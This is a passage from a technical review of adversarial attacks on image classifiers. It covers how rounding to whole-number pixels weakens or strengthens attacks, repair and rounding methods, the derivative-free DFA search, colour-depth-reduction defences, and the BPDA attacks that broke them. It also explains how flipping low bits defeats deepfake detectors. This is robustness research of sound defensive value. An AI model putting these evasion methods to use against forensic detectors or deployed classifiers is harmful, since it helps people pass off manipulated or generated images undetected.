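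The most likely explanation is that truncation, as described in the previous section, turns even a tiny decrease into a decrease of one full level and erases small increases. About half of C&W's changes disappear, and the other half become much larger while keeping the sign the attacker wanted. Rounding up enlarges small increases and erases small decreases, while rounding to the nearest level erases small changes in both directions.

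The linear model from the previous section can estimate the size of this effect. For a perturbation proportional to a Gaussian gradient with RMS size s, the share of the effect after truncation is (1/s) · Σ φ(k/s), summed over all whole numbers k, including zero and negative ones. The formula for rounding up is the same. (This is an original calculation. It ignores the overall darkening or brightening.)

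| RMS size before conversion | Effect left after nearest rounding | Effect left after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 3.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

At 0.2 levels, truncation doubles the attack's effect but also enlarges the perturbation. After truncation, about half the colour values differ from the original by a full level, so the RMS size is 0.71 levels, compared with 0.11 after nearest rounding. The comparison of success rates therefore favours truncation, because it doesn't adjust for perturbation size.

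Other results in *DMS* fit this explanation. As the learning rate of C&W (the size of its search steps) increased, success after nearest rounding rose to about 40%, while success after truncation and rounding up fell, as the model predicts if larger steps leave larger perturbations. The conversion method also mattered little for most other attacks. For PGD on CIFAR-100 and Inception v3, success rates were between 98.2% and 98.5% with all three methods. A more direct test would be to shuffle the signs of C&W's changes before truncating them, which should remove most of the advantage if the explanation is right.

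These results are harder to reconcile with the 20-tool study. C&W kept only 10% of its successes in that study, against 82% after rounding down in *DMS*, even though Bu and colleagues describe rounding down as the default conversion. However, they also say they used each tool's own conversion, so C&W's may have rounded to the nearest whole number. Their attack also had to produce a chosen label, whereas *DMS* counts any mislabelled picture as a success. The published descriptions don't show which difference matters more.

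The choice of conversion hardly matters for transfer attacks. *DMS* tests 12 attacks computed on Inception v3 or Inception v4 and averages their success rates over eight other networks. The averages for the three standard conversions never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

### Counterexamples that are not images

Verification tools try to prove that no perturbation within a given range changes a network's label. If the proof fails, some return a counterexample, which is an input in that range that the network labels differently. A complete tool always reaches the right answer given enough time. But Bu and colleagues point out that tools such as Planet and MIPVerify are complete only for networks that accept fractional inputs. For a classifier that accepts image files, their counterexamples may be spurious.

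In the tests on handwritten digits, Planet produced counterexamples for all 20 pictures, but only 46% of the counterexamples worked after conversion. MIPVerify found counterexamples for 42 of 100 pictures, and none worked after conversion. It searches for the closest counterexample, which lies on the decision boundary, so it has the same weakness as minimum-distortion attacks. DLV, which searches in discrete steps, succeeded on 90% of 20 pictures both before and after conversion.

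Rounding does not invalidate the proofs, because a proof for all fractional inputs also covers the whole-number ones. But when a tool reports that a network is vulnerable, its counterexample may fail after rounding. Such a counterexample doesn't show whether an attacker can fool the classifier with an image file, since another whole-number image in the range might work. Checking them all is impossible in practice. Even if each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit can change by only one level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, possible images.

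### How often do researchers check?

Bonnet and colleagues found that 22 of 25 conference papers (88%) produced fractional arrays. Two of the other three dealt with physical attacks, which involve real images because the attacker prints a pattern or shows it on a screen. The third, which introduced DDN, produced digital images with whole-number values, but compared DDN with attacks that didn't have to meet that requirement. Bonnet and colleagues add that the example pictures printed in such papers have been rounded for publication, so they may no longer fool the network.

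That count covers only 2019. Of the two more recent papers mentioned earlier, the 2025 one on multimodal language models checked whether its images still worked after saving, but the 2026 study by Mukta and colleagues reported success with changes too small to store. Two papers are too few to show whether this check has become more common.

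## How do attackers choose whole-number pixel changes that survive?

Most of the losses in the previous section come from attacks that compute a fractional result, convert it to whole numbers once at the end and never check the converted image. An attacker can avoid these losses by testing the saved image and repairing it, or by working in whole numbers from the start. The methods differ mainly in how much distortion they add and how often they run the network.

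### Whole-number steps and safety margins

Other iterative attacks can move in whole levels, as BIM does, but this may take much more work. Bu and colleagues made NES-PGD take steps of exactly one level within a limit of 10 levels. After conversion, 73% of its attacks on Inception v3 worked, up from 47% with adjustable steps. But the average number of queries rose from about 16,000 to 215,000, and the share of attacks that worked before conversion fell from 100% to 74%. A fixed step of one level is often too coarse for the last adjustments near the boundary. Two other black-box attacks, Bandits and GenAttack, did no better with fixed steps, probably because they also add random fractional noise.

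A second remedy is to go further past the decision boundary. C&W has a setting for this that requires the target label's raw score to exceed every other score by a chosen margin. Bu and colleagues tried three margins on photographs with Inception v3, and every attack succeeded before conversion. The RMS sizes below are calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

| Required margin | Success after conversion | RMS size in levels |
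|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 15 | 99% | 0.62 |
| 30 | 100% | 0.91 |

Doubling the size of the perturbation therefore turned an attack that almost always failed into one that almost always worked. The margin puts the picture further from the boundary and raises more of the changes above half a level, so they survive rounding. A perturbation of 0.62 levels is still far too faint for most people to notice.

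This remedy doesn't work for every tool. ZOO, which is roughly C&W with estimated gradients, found no adversarial examples with a margin of 15. DeepFool has an overshoot setting that multiplies its perturbation. Raising it from 1.02 to 2 increased the mean squared error 2.7 times, but the success rate after conversion rose only from 23% to 24%. This is surprising because a perturbation well past the boundary should survive. One possible reason is that DeepFool checks the label after applying the overshoot, so a larger overshoot may make it stop sooner, again close to the boundary.

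### Rounding inside the attack

DDN rounds the picture in every iteration. It keeps a budget ρ for the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Each iteration takes a step along the gradient, rescales the total perturbation to length ρ, and rounds and clips the picture to whole numbers from 0 to 255. It then adjusts ρ by a small percentage, depending on whether the rounded picture fools the network. At the end, DDN returns the successful picture with the smallest distortion. Every candidate is already a valid image, so saving the result doesn't change its pixels.

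Ordinary rounding changes the perturbation's length just after DDN has set it. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that this interferes with DDN's adjustment of ρ. They compared DDN with other attacks that they had combined with a better rounding method, described below, and allowed each attack 100 gradient computations. On an ordinary ResNet-50, DDN did worse than C&W, PGD₂ and even the iterative version of FGSM.

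### Repairing one value at a time

Carlini and Wagner's repair search uses the gradient to choose which pixel value of the rounded picture to change next. Each step moves to a neighbouring whole-number picture, so the method is a greedy search on a lattice.

The repair adds very little distortion. In one of Bu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, it raised C&W's success rate after conversion from 22.89% to 99.67%, while the mean squared error rose by less than 1%. The number of steps depended on how far C&W had already minimized the perturbation. After nine rounds of search for the smallest workable penalty weight c, the repair took up to 200,000 steps. With three rounds and a larger starting value, 60% of the attacks survived rounding without any repair, and the repair raised this to 100% in 237 steps. The distortion was practically the same in both cases, so searching longer for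 the smallest fractional perturbation did not help the attacker.

The search repeatedly needs a new gradient, which makes it hard to use against a black-box target. Photographs also have several hundred times as many colour values as images of digits, so there are far more possible changes to search.

### Rounding in the gradient's direction

A faster method uses a single gradient to decide how to round every value. The attacker computes the gradient at the fractional adversarial picture and rounds each value up if an increase helps the attack, and down if a decrease does. A value of 137.1 can therefore become 138, although 137 is much closer. Bu and colleagues compare this to running an extra FGSM-like step after the original attack. They tested it on four white-box attacks:

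| Attack | Success with the tool's own conversion | Success with gradient-guided rounding |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 77% | 97% |
| C&W | 10% | 82% |
| DeepXplore | 28% | 37% |
| DeepFool | 23% | 36% |

The mean squared error became 1.9 times as large on average, which corresponds to an increase of almost 40% in RMS size.

*DMS* uses the same rule and reports higher rates. On ImageNet pictures and Inception v3, C&W's success rate rose from 24.59% with nearest rounding to 96.32%. On ResNet-50 it rose from 27.21% to 96.53%, and on VGG16 from 33.71% to 92.67%. Any wrong label counted as a success in these attacks, while Bu and colleagues' test required C&W to produce a chosen label. This probably explains much of the difference between the 96% here and the 82% in their test.

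If the rounded picture still fails to fool the network, *DMS* adds a second stage. It compares the picture with a copy in which every value is one level higher. It then estimates how much each value contributes to the difference in the network's output using integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line between the two pictures. The 20% of values with the highest scores are raised by one level. *DMS* repeats the procedure with a copy that is one level darker and lowers the 20% that score highest there. This brought C&W's success rate to 97.59% on Inception v3 and 98.07% on ResNet-50. The gain is small, given that this stage can move up to 40% of all values by another full level.

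The method helps transfer attacks much less, because the gradient comes from the attacker's own network rather than the target. Across several hundred combinations of attack and target network, *DMS* improved the success rate by about one percentage point on average.

Gradient-guided rounding ignores how much distortion it adds. It can turn an intended change of 0.01 levels into a full level, even where the gradient is almost zero. Bonnet and colleagues tried the rule on FGSM attacks of less than one level against a ResNet-18. Whatever the attack's original size, its RMS size after rounding was typically about 0.7 levels, because about half the values moved by a full level and the rest returned to their original values. An attack that needed only 0.2 levels therefore became more than three times as large.

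### Weighing distortion against success

Bonnet and colleagues fix this by penalizing distortion. Their method works on the output of any attack. It assumes that the attacker has the original picture, the adversarial picture with fractional pixel values, and the network with its gradients.

Let u be the change that the attack computed for one colour value. The method allows only the two whole numbers on either side of u, so a change of 0.3 can become 0 or 1, and a change of 2.3 can become 2 or 3. With n colour values there are still almost 2ⁿ possible pictures. To choose among them, Bonnet and colleagues minimise

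squared distortion + λ · loss.

The squared distortion is the sum of the squared whole-number changes. The loss is the probability of the true label minus the probability of the wrong label that the attack aimed for or came closest to, and the attacker wants it to be negative. The non-negative number λ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a given reduction in the loss.

The exact loss depends on all the colour values together, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around the fractional picture. If g is the gradient for one colour value, raising that value by one level changes the loss by about g. The approximate change in loss is then a sum of separate terms, one for each colour value, so the method can decide whether to round each of the n values up or down separately instead of searching through 2ⁿ pictures.

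Write c for the larger of the two whole numbers, so the choice is between c and c − 1. Choosing c adds c² − (c − 1)² = 2c − 1 to the squared distortion and λg to the weighted loss. The method therefore chooses c if the sum of the two is zero or less, that is, if

λg ≤ 1 − 2c.

For u = 0.3, c is 1 and the condition becomes g ≤ −1/λ. Suppose the original red value is 137, the attack's unrounded value is 137.3, and λ is 10,000. The red value becomes 138 only if the gradient is −0.0001 or lower. With a gradient of −0.0002, the reduction in loss outweighs the added distortion, so the change becomes +1. With a gradient of −0.00005, an increase would still reduce the loss, but not enough to outweigh the added distortion, so the value returns to 137. If the gradient is positive, the value returns to 137 whatever λ is, because this reduces both the distortion and the loss.

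| Change u from the attack | Option closer to the original | Option further away | Condition for the option further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | +1 | g at or below −1/λ |
| 0.9 | 0 | +1 | g at or below −1/λ |
| 2.3 | +2 | +3 | g at or below −5/λ |
| −0.3 | 0 | −1 | g above 1/λ |

The rule treats u = 0.3 and u = 0.9 the same way, because both lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary rounding uses the fractional part of u to choose between the two whole numbers, but this rule ignores it. Going from 2 to 3 requires a gradient five times as strong as going from 0 to 1, because the squared distortion rises by 5 (from 4 to 9) instead of by 1.

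At λ = 0, only distortion matters, so rounding moves every value towards the original. If all changes are smaller than one level, this restores the original picture and undoes the attack. When λ is very large, only the sign of the gradient matters, which gives the rounding rule that *DMS* later used for its first stage. The best λ is the smallest one that still produces a wrong label.

### Finding λ in 18 tries

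As λ grows from zero, each colour value switches at most once from the option closer to the original to the one further away. The switch happens at λ = (1 − 2c)/g. About a quarter of the values never switch, because the closer option is also better for the attack. Bonnet and colleagues sort the remaining values by the λ at which they switch, which puts first those that reduce the loss most per unit of added distortion.

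The method then uses binary search to find how far down the list it has to go. It switches the first half of the list, runs the resulting picture through the network, and checks the label. If the label is wrong, fewer switches may be enough, and if it is still right, the attack needs more. Each test halves the part of the list that remains. Since 18 halvings are enough for a list of about 262,000 entries, the search on ImageNet pictures never needed more than 18 forward passes (single runs of the network). Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as two more passes. An attack with 100 gradient computations takes the equivalent of roughly 200 passes, so the rounding adds about a tenth to the total computation.

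The search checks the network's real output on the exact whole-number image that the attacker will save, so errors in the linear approximation can't make it accept an image that fails. Those errors can still put values in the wrong order, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020), allows more than two whole numbers for each value and replaces squared distortion with a measure of how easily a detector would notice the change. If squared distortion is kept, the method picks the allowed whole number closest to the ideal change, −λg/2. With only two options, this gives the rule above. As the number of options grows, the original attack matters less, and the rounding step becomes a small attack of its own.

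### How much of the attack comes back

Bonnet and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the NIPS 2017 contest. Against a ResNet-18, plain rounding ruined the attacks at the small perturbation sizes they normally use. With the new method, C&W, PGD₂ and iterative FGSM succeeded only slightly less often than their unrounded versions at each perturbation size. Simple FGSM improved, with a success rate about 10 percentage points higher than the unrounded version's at an RMS size of 0.4 levels. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, and the rounding step can undo the changes that help too little to justify their distortion.

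After a PGD₂ attack on a ResNet-50, the method rounded only 3.7% of the colour values away from the original to reduce the loss. It rounded another 26.5% back towards the original, which also reduced the loss.

The differences between attacks became small once they all used this rounding method to produce whole-number pixel values. C&W is normally considered much stronger than simpler attacks because it finds smaller fractional perturbations, but part of that advantage is lost when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers.

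Bonnet and colleagues also applied their rounding rule to DDN. They used it in place of the ordinary rounding in each iteration, and chose λ so that the rounded perturbation had the length that DDN had scheduled. This takes no additional forward passes, since the length of a perturbation can be computed without running the network. The new version did better than the original DDN, and also better than a fractional DDN with the new rule applied once at the end, which itself beat the original. Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage in rounding during the attack, but they compared it with plain rounding at the end. Using a good rounding rule seems to matter more than when the attacker applies it.

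### Rounding hinders attacks most on the weakest networks

Bonnet and colleagues also applied the new method to the four pictures from the previous section. Plain rounding had undone seven of the eight attacks on the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but all eight worked with the new method. The table gives RMS sizes in levels.

| Picture | Ordinary, plain rounding | Ordinary, new method | Adversarially trained, plain rounding | Adversarially trained, new method |
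|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7.16 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 9.84 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33 | 0.45 | 12.06 | 11.82 |

On the ordinary network, the whole-number images that fool the classifier are 27% to 65% more distorted than the ones that plain rounding spoiled, so requiring whole numbers makes the attacker's task harder. On the adversarially trained network, the new method repaired the three failed attacks with 2% to 3% less distortion. The requirement doesn't make the task harder there because the perturbation is already so large that a fraction of a pixel level hardly matters.

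Rounding does not make the ordinary network safer. It can erase perturbations of less than half a level, but attackers use perturbations that small because the network is so easy to fool that they need nothing larger. Bonnet and colleagues describe some networks, such as ResNet-18, as so vulnerable that the perturbation is a weak signal, which rounding partly destroys. Even after the increase, the perturbations on the ordinary network are about 20 times smaller than those on the adversarially trained one. Someone who compared the two networks by counting the careless attacks that rounding defeats could easily rank them in the wrong order.

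The success rates on the full set of 1,000 pictures follow the same pattern. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures from 92.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 69.1% for the adversarially trained one.

### Searching whole numbers without a gradient

A black-box attacker can't use gradient-guided rounding directly, because estimating the gradient takes many queries. Bu and colleagues estimate about 500,000 queries for a single Inception-sized picture if the attacker tests each colour value separately. They therefore developed DFA (derivative-free attack), which sends the classifier only pictures with whole-number pixel values. It needs the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels, but no knowledge of the network or its preprocessing.

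DFA starts with five random perturbations whose entries are whole numbers between −10 and 10. It adds each to the picture, queries the classifier and computes a score. The score is zero if the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it is one minus the probability of the second most likely label, or of the target label if the attacker wants a particular one. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. It calls the two perturbations with the lowest scores good and the other three bad.
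2. It picks one of the good perturbations at random and selects 10 of its entries.
3. For each selected entry, it checks whether more of the bad perturbations have a higher or a lower value there. If more have a higher value, it lowers the upper limit for that entry, and otherwise it raises the lower limit.
4. It draws new whole numbers for the selected entries within the narrower limits.
5. After making three new perturbations in this way, it queries the classifier with them and keeps the best five of all eight.

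In one example with a limit of 20 levels, the network labelled a photograph of a flamingo as a hook after 388 rounds, or a little under 1,200 queries at three per round. To save queries on photographs, DFA searches for a 100 × 100 pixel pattern and enlarges it to the size of the picture.

Bu and colleagues compared DFA with other black-box attacks on Inception v3, using 100 photographs. AutoZOOM is a version of ZOO that needs fewer queries. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the result when the attack aims for any wrong label, and the second is the result when it aims for a chosen label.

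| Attack | Success after conversion | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% / 96% | 4,746 / 12,740 |
| GenAttack | 93% / 84% | 4,008 / 12,369 |
| NES-PGD | 77% / 47% | 4,741 / 13,421 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% / 43% | 2,224 / 14,322 |
| Bandits | 12% / not supported | 4,595 / not supported |
| ZOO | 5% / 5% | 85,368 / 203,683 |

The query counts favour DFA's competitors because they include only the queries needed to find a fractional adversarial example, which might fail after conversion. DFA's count runs until it finds a picture that still fools the classifier when saved as a file. DFA's perturbations were also smaller than those of NES-PGD. When any wrong label counted as a success, their RMS size was about 4.1 levels, compared with 7.4 for NES-PGD. Rounding hardly weakens a perturbation of 7.4 levels, so NES-PGD probably lost so many successes because it stopped too close to the decision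 boundary. It could have avoided much of this loss by testing rounded pictures during the search.

DFA also fooled HGD on all 100 photographs. HGD is a defence that removes noise from pictures, and it won the defence track of the NIPS 2017 contest. Bu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 levels and said that this followed the contest, but the largest limit in the contest report was 16, so the result doesn't show that DFA would have beaten HGD under the contest's rules. On a public challenge with an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, DFA succeeded on only 10.5% of 200 digits, the same share as the best white-box attack listed at the time. Working in whole numbers removes the losses from rounding, but it doesn't make a robust network easier to fool.

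### Detectors of edited and generated images

Forensic classifiers detect edited or computer-generated images. Their users often receive the suspicious image as an ordinary file, so an attack has to change pixels by whole numbers. Tondi's 2018 attack on networks that detect edited images was one of the first to account for this. According to Bonnet and colleagues, it works iteratively in whole-number steps, as DDN does.

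*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) showed that flipping only the lowest bit of pixel values can be enough to defeat a detector of generated images. With full access to the detector, the attack reduced its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. After the attack, the detector ranked almost every generated image as more genuine than the real ones.

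An attacker who flips a value's lowest bit can't choose whether the value rises or falls. The flip helps the attack for about half the values, and the attacker can leave the others alone. In the linear model with a Gaussian gradient, these flips have half the effect of a full one-level sign attack, or the same effect as a fractional perturbation along the gradient with an RMS size of 0.4 levels (an original calculation). The perturbations that plain rounding spoiled on the ordinary ResNet-50 measured 0.23 to 0.33 levels, so even lowest-bit changes could probably fool many ordinary classifiers of photographs.

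Forensic detectors may be especially vulnerable to such changes, because a network that must be sensitive to differences of one level will also respond to those an attacker adds. Bonnet and colleagues report that networks for detecting hidden messages in images avoid pooling, a step that averages or merges neighbouring values, to preserve faint, fine-grained signals. They add that the distinction between this task and detecting edited images has become blurred.

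## Does reducing colour depth stop an attacker who knows about it?

Rounding to whole numbers does little to hinder an attacker because one level is a small step. A defender can make the step larger through colour-depth reduction, which means rounding every uploaded picture again, to far fewer values, before it reaches the network. This undoes many attacks whose designers did not expect it, but attackers who know about it have broken it on colour pictures by slightly changing their usual method.

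Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write the rounding as

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1) · x + ½⌋ / (k − 1),

where x is a colour value scaled to run from 0 to 1, k is the number of allowed values, and ⌊ ⌋ means dropping the fraction. On the scale from 0 to 255, the allowed values lie 255/(k − 1) levels apart. Papers usually give the depth in bits, and b bits allow k = 2ᵇ values.

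| Depth | Allowed values k | Gap in levels | What the network receives for 137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 1 | 137 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 8.2 | 139.8 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 17 | 136 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 36.4 | 145.7 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 255 | 255 |

### Results against attackers who did not expect it

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi first tested colour-depth reduction as a filter in front of the network. They ran up to eleven attacks on 100 images from each of three datasets, and none of the attacks took the filter into account. They saved the attacked images as 8-bit values before filtering, so the gains below come from the coarser rounding, not from saving. Each cell gives accuracy without the filter, then with it. The C&W results are for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label.

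| Pictures | Depth | Unattacked | FGSM | C&W | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 bit | 99.4% / 99.3% | 54% / 92% | 0% / 83% | 13% / 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 94.8% / 93.1% | 15% / 21% | 0% / 84% | 2% / 45% |
| ImageNet | 4 bits | 69.7% / 68.0% | 1% / 5% | 10% / 84% | 3% / 52% |

On colour pictures, the filter undid most C&W attacks but hardly any FGSM attacks. Ordinary saving also worked better against C&W than FGSM, for much the same reason. The FGSM attack on ImageNet changed each value by only about 2 levels, far less than the 17-level gap between the values the filter allows, yet only 5% of the pictures were classified correctly after filtering.

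Xu and colleagues did not recommend using the filter alone. They pointed out that an attacker who knows about 1-bit rounding can submit a picture whose values are all close to the middle of the scale, such as 125 or 130. The picture looks uniformly grey to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose.

They proposed a detector instead. It runs the network on the original picture and on one or more "squeezed" versions. For each squeezed version, it adds up the absolute differences between that version's class probabilities and the original's, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If the largest score exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the picture. The defender sets the threshold using unattacked pictures, so that the detector rejects no more than about 5% of them.

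The best detectors combined rounding with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. On colour pictures, they also used a filter that averages similar patches. These detectors caught 98% of successful attacks on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Rounding contributed little on CIFAR-10, where the median filter alone caught 84% and rounding alone, at its best colour depth, caught 45%. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 for a simplified detector that did not use rounding.

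In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues compared 3-bit rounding with four other transformations on ImageNet: JPEG compression, averaging over random crops, and two methods that rebuild the picture from randomly chosen pixels or from patches of clean photographs. Their attacker knew the network but not the transformation. Retraining the network on transformed pictures made every transformation much more effective against attacks computed on the old network. Colour-depth reduction was weak against attacks computed on the retrained network, even though the attacker still didn't know about the transformation. The two rebuilding methods worked better, with up to half the attacked pictures classified correctly. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the methods' randomness and the difficulty of differentiating through them.

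A third proposal, *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018), replaced each colour value in the network's input with a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every threshold that the value exceeds. With ten entries, the thresholds are 25.5 levels apart, so 168 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value from 154 to 178. Like colour-depth reduction, this discards fine detail, but it also lets the network respond to each range of brightness separately. Buckman and colleagues wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding raised the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

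### A gradient of zeros

The attacks on the filter and on Guo's transformations were computed without accounting for the defence, so the rounding could erase or distort the perturbations. An attacker could instead compute the gradient through the whole defended classifier, including the rounding, but this fails for a different reason.

Rounding to 3 bits turns every pixel value from 128 to 163 into 145.7. Raising a value of 137 slightly doesn't change the output, so the derivative of the rounding is zero there. The derivative doesn't exist at the cutoff of 163.9, where the output jumps by 36 levels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is the gradient with respect to the network's input multiplied by the derivative of the rounding, so every entry is zero. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it returns the original picture.

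*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that deprive attackers of a useful gradient. Rounding does this because it can't be usefully differentiated, while other defences use randomness or so many stages of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Hiding the gradient doesn't move the decision boundary further from the picture, so adversarial examples may still be just as close, and only one way of finding them has stopped working.

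### Keeping the rounding but replacing its derivative

Their remedy for rounding is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In its simplest form, the attacker calculates as if the rounding had a slope of 1:

1. Round the current attacked picture x to the allowed values, run the network on T(x), and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to T(x), which is an ordinary gradient of the network.
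3. Use it as the gradient with respect to x.
4. Move x a step in that direction, keep it within the perturbation budget, and start again from the new x.

Suppose a red value is 155, the attack moves one level at a time, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The network receives 145.7 for the first eight steps. The ninth step raises the value to 164, which is past the cutoff, so the network receives 182.1. This works because the attacker keeps the picture from before the coarse rounding, where small steps can add up.

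A slope of 1 is the staircase's average slope, because the staircase climbs one gap in height for every gap in width, though it is wrong at every point. Athalye and colleagues found that such slightly wrong gradients still lead to an adversarial example, though often after more iterations. The attacker has to keep the true rounding in the forward calculation. When they used the smooth substitute for both the forward and backward calculations, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

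Chen and colleagues use a closer substitute for the staircase, a weighted average of all the allowed values:

g(x) = Σ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ exp(−α|x − cₜ|), summed over t = 1, ..., k.

Here cₜ = (t − 1)/(k − 1) are the allowed values on the scale from 0 to 1. The nearest ones get the largest weights, and as α grows, g approaches the true rounding. For digits they set α to 10. With two allowed values, the slope of g is then 5 at the middle of the scale but about 0.05 at a pixel value of 51 out of 255 (this report's calculation). The substitute therefore directs the attack towards pixel values close enough to the cutoff to be worth changing. This helps only attacks that use the size of the gradient. A sign attack takes the same step with either substitute, because g never falls as x rises and so leaves every sign unchanged.

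### How much protection was left?

The first adaptive attack on feature squeezing was cruder than BPDA. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran a C&W-style search on the network without the rounding. After each step they checked whether the current picture fooled the classifier once rounded. They restarted from several random points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. On samples of up to 100 pictures, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture at 3 bits and on 99% to 100% of digits at every depth. The table converts their average distortions to RMS sizes.

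| Pictures | 8 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.3 | not tested | not tested |

Rounding did make the attacker's task harder, but by less than the CIFAR-10 figure suggests. When He and colleagues attacked a detector that combined 3-bit rounding with a median filter, they again succeeded on every picture, with an average RMS size of only 2.8 levels. A picture that gets past this detector normally has to fool the network after rounding too, so the first search must have missed smaller perturbations. On average, 3-bit rounding at most roughly tripled the distortion, which was still too faint to notice. The successful attacks also had a lower average detection score than ordinary pictures, 0.168 against 0.225.

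Xu and colleagues replied with tests on digits. They ran He's attack against their own network with a much stricter threshold, and its success rate fell from 100% to 68%, or to 24% when the attack had to produce the least likely label. When they limited the change to each pixel to 76.5 levels, a common limit for digits, the rate fell to 1%. They have a fair point about He's choice of threshold, but the 1% result is less convincing because He's attack minimises Euclidean length and they merely clipped its perturbations afterwards. An attack built for that limit would spread its changes differently. They did not repeat the test on colour pictures. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings readily get past the combined detector with minimal visible distortion.

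Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Two of the nine involve rounding:

- **Thermometer encoding.** Without adversarial training, it had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Buckman's own attack with a limit of about 8 levels. BPDA reduced this to 0%, and to 1% with half the limit. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had learned to resist a weak attack.
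- **Guo's transformations.** BPDA with a slope of 1 bypassed colour-depth reduction. For the strongest of the five transformations, the attack produced a chosen wrong label every time and reduced accuracy to 0%, with an RMS size of about 1.3 levels. (The paper's text gives a size ten times larger, but its table and the stated relative distortion both fit the smaller one.) It gives no separate figure for colour-depth reduction.

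Chen and colleagues confirm with their own substitute that reducing colour depth adds little protection for colour pictures. Handwritten digits are an exception because most of their pixels are far from any rounding cutoff.

### Recognising a broken test

A weak attack and a strong defence both produce high accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to a weak attack:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
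- An attack without access to the network beats one with full access.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack still fails on some pictures.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second of these before anyone broke it. The network still classified 80% of the pictures correctly under Buckman's white-box attack, but only 67% when the adversarial examples were made on a different network.

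A fair test of a rounding defence therefore needs the true rounding in the forward pass and a usable substitute for it in the backward pass. It should also include a gradient-free attack, such as the DFA search described earlier, to check the substitute. If the gradient-free attack does better, the gradient attack needs more work and its result is weak evidence about the defence. Athalye and colleagues add that the designers should settle every detail of the defence before the final attack, and that a picture should count as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

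The attacked pictures must also consist of whole numbers. Otherwise the defence may get credit for stopping adversarial examples that would not have survived saving anyway, or blame for missing ones that nobody could upload. With 2, 4 or 16 allowed values (1-bit, 2-bit or 4-bit rounding), this makes no difference to the network's input, because every cutoff lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, as 127.5 does. Saving a fractional picture can't move a value across such a cutoff, so the network receives the same input before and after (an original observation, which ignores exact ties). An attack that fools the network through this rounding therefore still works after the picture is saved. Saving can still affect a detector that also uses the picture before colour reduction, because it alters that input.

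### Does the attacker's effort count as protection?

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that an adaptive attack takes knowledge and work. Xu and colleagues note that He's attack took about 20 seconds per digit, some 60 times as long as plain C&W. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness, because slowing an attack down does not move the picture any further from being misclassified. Twenty seconds is also a short time for an attacker who needs only one successful picture.

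Secrecy is a better argument, but few of these researchers want to rely on it. Guo and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works, but they tested their transformations against attackers who didn't know about them. Secrecy also doesn't stop query attacks such as DFA.

Randomising the cutoff for rounding can hide it even from an attacker who has read the source code. When Xu and colleagues chose the cutoff for 1-bit rounding at random around the middle of the scale, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attack prepared for three different cutoffs succeeded 46.5% of the time, but with larger and often conspicuous changes to the image. Neither attack used BPDA for the rounding. Athalye and colleagues broke other randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws,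 which should help an attacker here too.

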